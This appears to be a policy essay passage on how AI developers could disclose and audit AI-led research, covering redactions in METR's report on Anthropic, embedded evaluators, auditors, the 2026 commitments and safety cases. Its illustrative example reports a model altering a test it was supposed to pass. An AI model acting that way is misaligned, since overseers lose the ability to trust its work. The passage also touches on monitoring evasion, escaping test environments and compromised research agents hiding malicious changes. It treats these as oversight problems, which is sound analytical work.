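> Models wrote 85% of our merged code, designed 40% of our experiments and chose 5% of our research questions. We accepted 300 changes to the training process. A named researcher approved 240 of them in advance, and we accepted the other 60 on automatic tests alone. We asked researchers who had not worked on the changes to predict the effects of 50, chosen at random. In 9 cases, the explanation of the change didn't help them predict its effects. We have removed 4 of those changes and are still testing the other 5. In two incidents, a model altered a test that it was supposed to pass. We found one after a day and the other after three weeks. An outside evaluator saw the records of all 300 changes but not our training data.

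The count of unexplained changes would be the easiest to manipulate. Developers who only asked whether anybody had an explanation could report zero, because a model can always write one. A prediction test is harder to pass. The invented company's 9 failures out of 50 suggest that it could not adequately explain about 54 of the 300 changes, although with a sample that size the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 90.

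Reporting incidents gives a developer a reason to look less hard for them, since poor monitoring finds fewer. A developer can help correct for this by also reporting how long incidents took to detect and how many planted faults its monitoring caught.

### Trade secrets and security

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

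Security is another reason for caution about disclosure. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. A public list of the changes that no person reviews would help such an attacker decide where to hide a malicious change.

These are good arguments against publishing training methods, but they do little to justify withholding totals. Nobody can copy a training method from learning that 60 of 300 changes went through without a person's approval. Such a number may embarrass a company without being dangerous. Cases like the 80% estimate are harder, because readers can't judge the conclusion without evidence that might help a competitor.

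One solution is to give such evidence to people who will keep it confidential. The confidential summaries that state laws require only partly do this, because the developer writes them and chooses what to include. thezvi supports a stronger version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for an extended period, with access to its staff and systems, so they can investigate a surprising figure in a report instead of accepting it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. During the 11-week assessment, METR changed its view of what might slow progress several times as it received more detailed information, which a reviewer who read only one report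 would not have had.

This arrangement is vulnerable because the company can end it. Mother Jones reports that evaluators' access depends on company policy and that they have far less independence than bank examiners. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and its work would be much harder without their cooperation. So far there is little sign that this has made METR reluctant to criticize them. In May it said that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November it said that the company may have crossed a threshold it had denied reaching. However, outsiders would not know if an evaluator had withheld other criticisms.

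An auditor with a legal right to the records wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill to see them. Illinois will require audits that give auditors this right, but they won't have to check whether a developer's account of a change is true.

The most promising combination would be published totals, full evidence for embedded evaluators, and someone other than the developer to settle disputes about redactions. That person could approve removing a training recipe but refuse to remove a figure that is merely unwelcome. Anthropic currently makes these decisions itself. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it decided what to redact from the report, so it had commercial reasons to care how the report read, whichever outcome they favored.

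### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match it. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

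Only the commitment to evaluators requires a specific action from a specific company, and the company could withdraw even that. The access for METR's six employees is a concrete result of this commitment, but McCandlish says the 11-week assessment began well before the commitment and is separate from it. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

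On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could in principle examine how models take part in research, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". In November, Mother Jones still described independent auditing requirements as slowly taking shape.

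Anthropic's stock market filing carries more legal weight than either promise because US securities law can make a company liable for materially false statements in it. The company's claim that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold is therefore one of the few statements about AI-led research that someone could sue over. But the law protects investors, and accurately describing a danger in a filing doesn't oblige the company to reduce it.

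OpenAI has proposed a stricter step, which would require a developer to have a safety case before continuing a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers have long used them for things like nuclear plants and railways. For a training run, the argument might be that the model can't leave its test environment, that people can stop the run, and that monitoring would detect attempts to interfere with either safeguard.

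The main advantage of a safety case is that developers make it before the training run. Most of the disclosures described here come after the work is done, and a model can do harm inside a company long before its release. But a run can invalidate its own safety case, because the model at the end may be able to do things that the model at the start couldn't. If models also propose changes to the training process during the run, developers would have to state in the case which changes require a new one. For example, a new source of training data might need only a repeat of the fixed tests, whereas a change to the monitoring would stop the run until someone had approved a new case.

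Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion. METR could publish its objections but had no power to stop anything. OpenAI's safety case is only a proposal, so no developer has to follow it. If developers adopt it but judge their own cases, outside reviewers will have no more power than METR had.
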